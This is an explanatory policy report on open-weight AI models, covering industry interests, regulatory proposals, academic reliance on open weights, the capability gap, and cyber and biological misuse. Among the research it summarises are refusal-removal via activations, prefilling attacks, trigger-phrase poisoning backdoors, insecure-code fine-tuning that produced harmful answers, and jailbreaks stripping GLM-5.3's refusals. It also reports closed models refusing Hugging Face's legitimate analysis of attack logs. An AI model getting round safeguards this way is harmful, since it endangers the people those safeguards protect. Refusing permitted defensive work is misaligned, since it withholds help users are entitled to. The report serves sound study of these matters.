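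Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed about safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years.

### Who gains

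Critics find Anthropic's position convenient. Techdirt argues that testing would catch a dangerous model however its developer made it, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. This overlooks Amodei's main worry, that China's government will gain more powerful AI than the United States has. Testing before release does nothing about a model that a government keeps for its own army. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya reasonably objects that this argument is about which state should have the capability, not about safety.

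| Group | Commercial interest | Position on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models, which cheap open ones can undercut | Did not sign |
| OpenAI and Google | Mostly the same, though both publish some weights | Signed late |
| Nvidia, AMD and Intel | Sell chips to people who train or run models | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave | Rent out computers that can run open models | Signed |
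| Application companies such as Notion and Zoom | Can save money and avoid depending on one supplier | Signed |
| EleutherAI and Mistral | Need to be able to publish weights | Signed |

Chip makers have as clear an interest as Anthropic. Axios notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the general strategy, in which a company helps make a complementary product cheap so that customers buy more of what it sells. Free models make chips and rented servers more useful. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out servers, have mixed interests because they are also large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively.

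A company can profit from a rule that costs it money. If testing costs an incumbent $5 million but keeps out a competitor that would have taken $50 million of its profits, the incumbent gains $45 million. Anthropic would have to put its own models through the testing it wants, but this doesn't prove good faith, though supporters may take it as proof.

### Interests and evidence

A speaker's financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Suppose a closed laboratory would warn about open weights with 90% probability whether they were dangerous or safe, because the warning helps its sales either way. The warning is then no evidence of danger, and a listener should judge the danger on other evidence. The same reasoning applies to a chip maker's assurance that open models are safe.

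That evidence may differ by field. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, closed commercial models refused to analyze the attack logs for security reasons, so Hugging Face used open models it could run itself. The incident supports the signatories' argument about cyber defense, but it provides little evidence about biology, where Amodei's point that defense is slow is plausible.

Industry forecasts need the same checking. In 2024, Encina Advisors predicted that substantial parts of California's AI industry would shut down or leave if SB 1047 passed, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which publishes CalChamber Alert, led a coalition against the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the prediction.

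To show regulatory capture, a critic would need evidence about how a rule came about and what it does. Drafts and lobbying records might show that an incumbent wrote a provision that burdens competitors without reducing any identifiable danger. Other evidence could include an incumbent campaigning against exemptions for small developers, or withdrawing its support once a rule covered its own models. After a law took effect, researchers could compare developers just above and just below the threshold. If those above it stopped publishing while tests found nothing dangerous in their models, that would suggest the rule was limiting competition more than protecting the public. A fall in releases alone wouldn't be enough, because a useful safety rule would also stop some of them.

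The current evidence for capture through compliance costs is weak. The FRONTIER Act reserves its audits for companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI, so the audits would not burden smaller competitors. Some of the resistance to audits also comes from industry. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the trade group NetChoice objected in June that the auditing rules in the earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft could expose trade secrets. Anthropic's support for exempting academic and startup models is only slight evidence against capture, because the open models most likely to take its customers are capable enough to need testing.

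Companies can also capture a law by weakening it. Two union presidents called the same draft a "giveaway to the AI industry" because it would have overridden state laws. Anthropic's October bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic tried to shape the law, but the bill's strict test for blocking a model would have protected open laboratories too.

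## What university research depends on

A law can exempt every university and still damage academic research if it leads companies to stop publishing the weights of models that academics study. A company deciding whether to publish has little reason to consider the loss to academics, because they don't pay for published weights.

Any research lost to a law slowing frontier AI would be hard to measure because the papers would never be written. But several researchers have counted how many existing papers use open-weight models and where those models come from, which gives some idea of what research the law could interrupt.

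### Research that needs weights

Interpretability researchers explain a model's behavior by examining its activations, the intermediate results of its calculations. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for what makes chat models refuse harmful requests. They gave harmful and harmless instructions to 13 open-weight models, six of them from Chinese companies, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a single pattern. When the team removed that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when the team added it, the models refused harmless ones. The team couldn't have done this through a company's ordinary service, which doesn't let customers read or change activations.

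Researchers who study safety training often need a model's weights from before and after the training. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind compared a safety-trained Llama 2 model with its original version, token by token. The training had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer, so an attacker who supplied the opening words of a harmful answer could often get the model to finish it. The team then fine-tuned the model on answers that start harmfully and turn into refusals. This reduced the success rate of attacks that supplied five harmful tokens from about 42% to 3%. Companies rarely sell access to the version of a model from before safety training.

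Studies of poisoned data require control over a model's training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Training the largest model once would cost around $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and the team trained dozens of models. The team tested another attack by resuming training from a published intermediate version of Pythia, an approach much closer to what a university can afford.

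Researchers can reproduce an evaluation only if the model stays the same. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime and found that its accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, after OpenAI changed the model behind the service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models generally don't come with enough information for reliable comparisons, and that higher reported performance alone doesn't justify choosing one for research. That standard is sensible for a scientist who wants to know why one model outperforms another, though it is too strict for a doctor choosing a tool.

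### Research that can use a company's service

Many studies need only a model's answers, not its weights. For example, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often ten models invented academic references. The average rate was 41.3% for the five open-weight models and 42.3% for the five closed ones. The lowest and highest rates both came from closed models, GPT-5-mini at 11.4% and Haiku 4.5 at 56.8%. A study of the products students use has to include closed models, but once the companies retire those versions, other researchers will be able to repeat only the open-weight half of the experiment.

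Social scientists who use an open model to sort interviews or newspaper articles can also usually switch to a company's paid service, if they can afford it and are allowed to send their data outside the university.

### How many papers use open models

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) reports the largest count so far, based on the full text of 21 million scientific articles. Dunivin searched for the names of language models with a dictionary, then used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, with about 89% accuracy. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

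Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Llama, from those that used several. Researchers usually use one family as a tool for a task and several to compare models. The table shows the share of 2026 papers in each group that used the main open-weight families.

| Model family | Developer | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
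| Llama | Meta, US | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google, US | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral, France | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI, China | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open-weight family | | 44.0% | 87.2% |

The two groups together contain 45,125 papers from 2026, and about 72% of them used at least one open-weight model family. Among the single-family papers that used an open-weight family, 60.5% used a Chinese one. Those papers were about 27% of all single-family papers.

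Much of this use is in China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that among papers that relied on a single model family in 2026, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. The 9.2% figure is the better guide to what an American ban would interrupt, although it also covers Europe and the rest of the world. It is rather uncertain, because Dunivin could identify the authors' countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen alone. It also excludes papers that compare models, which use Chinese models far more often.

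Figures for American authors alone are available in one field, software engineering. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) found that 25.0% of language-model papers written entirely at US institutions used only open models, and another 40.3% used both open and commercial ones. Roughly two-thirds therefore used at least one open model, though the count includes small, old models such as Google's BERT from 2018.

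These numbers don't show that scientists value openness for its own sake. Dunivin points out that if they did, researchers in China would also favor open models from other countries, and they don't. Many authors probably chose Qwen because it was cheap and good enough. If new open models stopped appearing, those authors could switch to a service with little harm to their work, but interpretability researchers could not.

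### The computing power academics have

Surveys from before 2025 describe hardware that is now old, but they show the scale at which most academics worked. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median accepted paper used four chips, and Llama was the most common model. Most papers didn't list their hardware, so the team also surveyed 229 authors. Among the papers where the team could compare the survey answer with the published figure, 46% had used more chips than they reported.

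A National Science Foundation workshop report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), described a common arrangement in which each researcher had about one workstation chip with 48 gigabytes of memory and colleagues shared a handful of machines with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. This hardware can be enough to train a small model. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) showed that four chips could reproduce the 1-billion-weight version of Pythia in 18 days.

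Memory limits what a group can do with published weights. Running a model takes about two bytes per weight, while ordinary training takes about 16, because the program also stores corrections and running averages for every weight. Four A100s with 80 gigabytes each have 320 gigabytes, so the largest models they can hold are

- 320 ÷ 2 = 160 billion weights to run a model
- 320 ÷ 16 = 20 billion weights to train all of it.

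Training only a small set of added weights raises the second limit considerably. But even an eight-chip machine can't hold GLM-5, which needs 744 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. A median project therefore depends on companies publishing small models, most of which fall below the bills' compute thresholds. The danger to such a project comes from rules that also cover small models, such as liability for every derivative or a ban based on a model's origin.

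Shared facilities can let researchers study models too large for their own hardware. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. The facility runs the model, and a researcher's program reads or alters its activations over the internet. This works only for models whose weights the facility can get.

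The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation matched researchers with computing time, data and models from federal agencies and companies. In 2025 it invited proposals for an operations center to support the program over a longer term. Obernolte and Beyer, who now sponsor rival safety bills, introduced the CREATE AI Act together that year to establish the resource in law.

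California's CalCompute is still at the planning stage. SB 53 provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Even after a favorable report, the state would have to pay for the cluster and build it, so CalCompute can't soon make up for models that companies decide not to publish.

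Public computing could eventually help universities train their own models. A national program could cover the cost of a model like Apertus, but keeping up is harder. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Lambert estimated the Allen Institute's budgets at around $100 million and said he could already see its models falling behind, even though research relied on them. He thought that raising that much again would mostly require befriending a billionaire. Ball suggested sovereign wealth and pension funds, but expected a few bleak years for open models first.

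### Proposals against Chinese models

Because so many open-weight models come from China, a law against Chinese AI could affect universities more than a law on frontier safety. Sen. Hawley introduced the broadest proposal in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in Washington. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI from China and exports of AI to it, including open models, according to Just Security. It would also prohibit Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese organizations. Violations of the trade bans would carry the same penalties as violations of export-control law, up to 20 years in prison if willful.

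The bill would cover a university whether or not it received federal money. A student who downloaded a new Qwen model from a Chinese website would probably be importing it. It is less clear whether downloading a copy already on an American server would count, and the import ban doesn't obviously forbid using a model downloaded earlier. The export ban could also cause trouble for American laboratories that publish their models' weights, since anyone in China can download them. Congress has not passed the bill.

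The second proposal is a set of recommendations, not a bill. On 20 November 2026, Reps. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, published a joint report from the two House committees they chair. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later removed at public expense. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in the foreword that models are harder to trace than equipment because developers can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

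The chairmen would bar Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver process, from federal systems and federal contract work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the same restrictions among the report's 12 recommendations, along with an American open-weight initiative. Neither account mentions a ban on research grants.

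As described, the recommendation would stop a professor from using Qwen on a defense contract but not on an ordinary grant. An agency uses a contract to buy something for its own use, such as a study for the Defense Department, whereas a grant supports research that a university has proposed, which is how the National Science Foundation funds most academic computer science. The recommendation would probably also apply to national laboratories that universities run for the Energy Department.

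Congress could easily write a broader restriction. The law it passed against Huawei and ZTE in 2018 stops agencies from contracting with any organization that uses the companies' equipment as an essential part of any system, even if that system has nothing to do with the contract. It also forbids spending grant money on the equipment. A similar law for AI models could require a university with one defense contract to look for Qwen across its whole campus. The grant rule would have less effect, because downloading weights is free.

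| Measure | What it forbids | University with only a federal research grant |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's 2025 bill | Importing AI from China, exporting it to China, and much joint research | Covered, like everyone else |
| House chairs' recommendations | Chinese models in federal systems, contract work and high-risk infrastructure functions | Probably not covered |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | DeepSeek products in civilian agencies, including products built with them | Not covered, unless it supplies an agency |

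The order in the last row is already in force. The department issued it under a 2018 law on federal supply chains and published it on 20 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions, but a university that fine-tuned a DeepSeek model for a public health agency could still lose the agency as a user. Johnson (2026) reports in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that one of the department's reasons is that DeepSeek sends data to servers in China. That applies to the company's own service but not to weights running on a university's computer.

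According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), as of mid-October the government had chosen purchasing bans over a general ban and had not put any developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for distillation. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons. Listing restricts what Americans can send to a company, but not what they can download from it. Congress has also considered a milder bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

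The House chairmen have some evidence for their concern. Their report cites research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. It also describes testers cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. These findings are good reasons not to use untested models in power stations.

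They are also reasons to let academics study the models. The chairmen themselves want the United States to evaluate Chinese models systematically, and university security groups are well placed to help. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would hide these models from American researchers while leaving them available to everyone else. This is a strong argument against an import ban like Hawley's but a weak one against a purchasing rule. The Atlantic Council makes a similar distinction, accepting debate about particular models but opposing a categorical ban. An exemption for research on isolated computers would remove most of the conflict.

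Researchers also can't switch models as easily as companies can. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and the hardest one within six months. A company only needs another model that can do the same task, but a doctoral student who has spent two years studying Qwen's internals would have to start again with a new model.

### Rules for cloud providers

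Researchers without enough chips rent them from cloud companies, so rules for those companies could affect researchers too. Of the five main bills, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to setting such rules. It would require the Energy Department's plan for permanent oversight to outline monitoring of cloud computing. Cloud companies would not have to report anyone unless Congress acted on that plan.

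SB 1047 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to collect identity and payment details from any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model. The rule applied only to clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips, so it would have exempted universities' own machines. Most academic customers would not have had to provide these details either. Four H100s running continuously for 123 days, the median project length in the survey by Hao and colleagues, perform about 1.7 × 10²² useful operations, less than a five-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold for a covered model.

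Rules based on nationality would affect more researchers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the department require licenses when foreigners use controlled chips over a network. A university that lent computing time to a collaborator in Beijing might then need a license, even for a small experiment.

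### Can researchers manage without new open models?

Researchers could keep using the copies of model weights they already have, which is a good answer to these worries for much of science. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined about half a million papers and found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. In every field, the models were typically at least three years old. Nearly three-quarters of those adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights, and most of the use it counted involved vision models, which recognize things in images. A biologist counting cells with a model from 2021 would be little affected if companies stopped publishing new language models.

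Language-model research moves faster. In Dunivin's single-family papers, Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026 as researchers switched to newer models. Some questions also can't be studied with an old model. For example, to learn why models behave differently when they recognize a test, researchers need a model that can do so.

Trišović and colleagues suspect that science already loses something by relying on small models. Papers that used a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, after the team adjusted for field and year. Well-funded groups can afford larger models and also tend to be cited more, so the larger models may not be the cause.

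Another reply is that closed laboratories can give researchers access, and sometimes this works well. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. These outside researchers made an important safety discovery without GPT-4o's weights. Other academics used small Qwen models to find out what such training had changed inside a model. OpenAI studied GPT-4o's internals, but outsiders couldn't repeat that part of the work.

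Access also lasts only as long as the company and the government allow it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about 100 papers had used. It then agreed to keep the model available to researchers. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, by Lambert and Xu, describes how the US government prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. Because foreign students make up so much of the field, a rule like that can leave some members of a university group unable to use the models their colleagues use.

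Companies may also restrict access for their own reasons. According to Zhou, Anthropic stopped letting users edit a conversation's history in October, in response to distillation attempts. Researchers edit histories to see how a model reacts to words it never wrote, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2. An access program could exempt approved academics from this limit, and a secure facility could let them study activations without taking the weights off-site. A law could require companies to provide such access, but others could check the results only if the companies also kept old models running for years.

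In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. But he takes the closed laboratories' safety arguments seriously. He argues that safeguards on a hosted model are imperfect but better than none, and that a small, stable group of large companies is easier to regulate and hold liable.

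Artzi's main concern is funding. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity needed to train a model. He suspects that Chinese industrial policy covers part of that cost, which would leave universities elsewhere dependent on Beijing's plans. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Academics could therefore lose their main source of new weights even if Congress passed no bill.

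The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an American source of open-weight models. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. At present they don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The plan would suit most academics, who can work with a model that is a year or two old if they know another is coming. It would not help them if the laboratories chose to forgo antitrust protection and keep their weights private.

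## Whether a slowdown works if open-weight models are exempt

Exempting open-weight models from a law that slows frontier AI, as most academics would want, could defeat the law's purpose. If only developers of closed models slow down, open models will get closer to the frontier and may eventually become the frontier. People would then have much the same capabilities almost as soon as they would without the law, but in models that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

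The published texts and summaries of the main bills don't explicitly exempt open-weight models. Many of these models would still fall outside the bills, either because they took too little compute to train or because their developers are in China.

### The case for covering open models

When the strongest closed models are well ahead of open ones, organizations with access to them have time to fix weaknesses before anyone publishes an open model that is equally good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap as a window for this work. Anthropic used the gap this way in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer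 and colleagues (2026).

A law that slowed only closed laboratories would shorten the time defenders have between closed models reaching a dangerous ability and open models reaching it. Suppose that without the law, closed models would reach the ability in June and open models in December, giving defenders six months. If the law delayed closed models until October, and open laboratories didn't depend on them, open models would still reach the ability in December, and defenders would have only two months.

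With an exemption, the law could also lose the support of the companies it covers. A closed laboratory that slowed down might lose customers to an open rival that didn't, and would have a good reason to ask Congress for relief. It could even publish its own weights to qualify for the exemption, although it would give up much of its income.

### Estimates of the gap

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in time. They take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

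If the gap is counted back from today, it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Two careful people can therefore give different figures for the same model, depending on which date they count from.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models since January had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

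CAISI found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI gave each of 35 models an overall score fitted to their results on 16 sets of tests. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, a model about eight months older.

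DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

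Open developers may have trained on the public questions, so private tests are probably the better guide to ability. But CAISI's private programming test also involves a different kind of task, rewriting a whole program in another language. Some of the larger gap may therefore reflect open models' weakness at long tasks rather than inflated scores on short ones.

The gap also varies by subject. Doubleword's *Prediction*, on an AI company's blog, found that open models had cut their lag in coding from 15 months to a month or two but had fallen further behind on most other tests. In hacking, the gap is six to seven months by Epoch AI's latest estimate, given in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can finish. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model,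 from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), had overall abilities similar to those of a closed model released six months earlier.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability of the best open models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
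| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

It is harder to tell whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI had measured a 6-to-10-month gap in hacking through most of 2025, so open models had gained ground there. Mozilla found that the length of task that open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months even without a slowdown.

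Such extrapolations have a poor record. Doubleword extended one trend line and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Doubleword's own average gap over 18 tests was almost flat, at just under five months.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge open models by what people can do with them. They argue that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. By that standard, open models have come much closer to the frontier, even if the gap in months has hardly changed.

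### An illustration of catching up

A simple model can illustrate, but not forecast, how long open laboratories might take to catch up if only closed ones slowed down.

Let L be the gap in months, and let closed laboratories slow to a fraction r of their old speed. Open laboratories get a share d of their progress from closed ones, for instance through distillation, and that share slows down too. In one month the closed frontier now makes r months of progress at the old speed, while open models make (1 − d) + dr. The gap therefore shrinks each month by

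(1 − d) + dr − r = (1 − d)(1 − r),

and it closes after

L / ((1 − d)(1 − r)) months.

If open models start six months behind and closed laboratories run at half speed, open models catch up in 12 months when their progress is fully independent of those laboratories (d = 0) and in 24 months when half of it depends on them (d = 0.5). The table keeps closed laboratories at half speed and varies the gap and d.

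| Gap at the start | Independent (d = 0) | A quarter dependent (d = 0.25) | Half dependent (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 21 months | 32 months |

With independent open laboratories, a slowdown would therefore last six months if Raschka's three-month estimate of the gap is right, and well over a year if CAISI's eight-month estimate is. A mild slowdown is much less vulnerable, because if closed laboratories kept 90% of their speed, independent open ones would need five years to close a six-month gap.

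A stricter slowdown doesn't buy more time before open models catch up. Closed laboratories lose 1 − r months of progress each month, so by the time the gap closes they have lost

(1 − r) × L / ((1 − d)(1 − r)) = L / (1 − d) months.

The final delay does not depend on r, the speed at which closed companies work during the slowdown. If open laboratories are independent and six months behind, the frontier arrives six months late whether closed companies work at half speed for a year or stop completely for six months. After that, open laboratories advance the frontier at the old speed, so the delay stops growing.

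A slowdown that exempts open-weight models is more useful because those models depend on closed laboratories, so it slows them as well. This dependence also makes overtaking harder than catching up, since an open laboratory that has drawn level has nobody ahead to copy. If it then progressed only at its independent speed, 1 − d, it would pull ahead only if 1 − d were greater than the closed laboratories' slowed speed, r. At d = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the two groups would stay level.

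None of the estimates above measures d, and it probably varies by subject. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models block much of this work, so anyone copying them would collect few examples of it. Open laboratories may therefore depend heavily on closed ones for ordinary programming but much less for hacking, where they have to do their own training. If so, slowing closed laboratories would delay open models less in hacking, one of the areas that worry people most, than in ordinary programming.

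### What the illustration leaves out

The model assumes that open laboratories can maintain their pace, but they may run short of chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Pukar Hamal, who runs an AI security company, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the chips and data for a competitive frontier model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following month, so Hamal's claim now looks too strong. A chip shortage could still matter more as open laboratories approach the frontier and have less to copy. But American companies that had to cut back their research might rent out their spare computing power, including to open laboratories.

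The model also assumes that one law covers all closed laboratories. An American law wouldn't slow closed laboratories abroad, such as Alibaba, which keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed. A foreign company could overtake the slowed American ones without publishing any weights, and extending the law to open-weight models wouldn't prevent that.

Some open laboratories may stop publishing weights as their models improve, because the company with the best model could earn a great deal by selling access to it. Meta, which once published the leading open models, released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as a service. Other laboratories may hold weights back for safety. In August, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.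 If laboratories make these choices as they near the frontier, open weights might never quite catch up.

The published gaps cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A limit on training would apply to those private models too, so closed models' lead over open-weight ones at the start of a slowdown is probably longer than three to eight months.

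### Evidence of added danger

An open model's marginal risk is the harm it lets people do beyond what they could already do. It is highest for the first open model at a new level of capability, especially if closed models at that level refuse to help attackers.

Evidence of this kind of risk in hacking grew quickly during 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11. The network had no active defenders and a deliberately built-in attack route, so the result applies best to small, badly protected organizations.

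GLM-5.3 followed a few weeks later. Epoch AI researchers tested whether it could exploit the delay between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model studied fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but hadn't yet sent to users, and built working attacks on six recent releases, each for about $1,000 of computing.

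The model's built-in refusals offered little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government tests of similar models had similar results. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-development tasks that CAISI gave it. These tests understate the problem, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals entirely.

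Such experiments show what open models can do, but not how much damage people have done with them. In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

Security researchers then disclosed so many serious vulnerabilities that people began to speak of Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" might be too mild a word for a period of expensive, difficult repairs, but he still thinks people can get through it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, the attacker would also have to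 bring victims to a malicious website.

The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because attackers could cause a rise in known vulnerabilities, but so could defenders who use AI to search their own software. Lambert's experience does count against the most dramatic predictions about open models, though it covers only a few months.

There is less evidence about biological misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that the safeguards are weak but not whether the model would help anyone make a weapon. The stakes are higher than in hacking because defenses against a new disease take much longer to develop.

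### How open models help defenders and researchers

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not just a few closed companies. A company with a powerful closed model decides which defenders may use it, and it may not include a volunteer who maintains important software. Hugging Face had to use open models to investigate July's break-in because closed ones rejected its requests.

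Open models are also cheaper. In AISI's tests, a hacking task cost $15.17 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and both models could solve it reliably. For the same money, a small team could search its own code for flaws more than twice as many times with the cheaper model. But attackers would pay the lower price too, so price alone doesn't favor either side.

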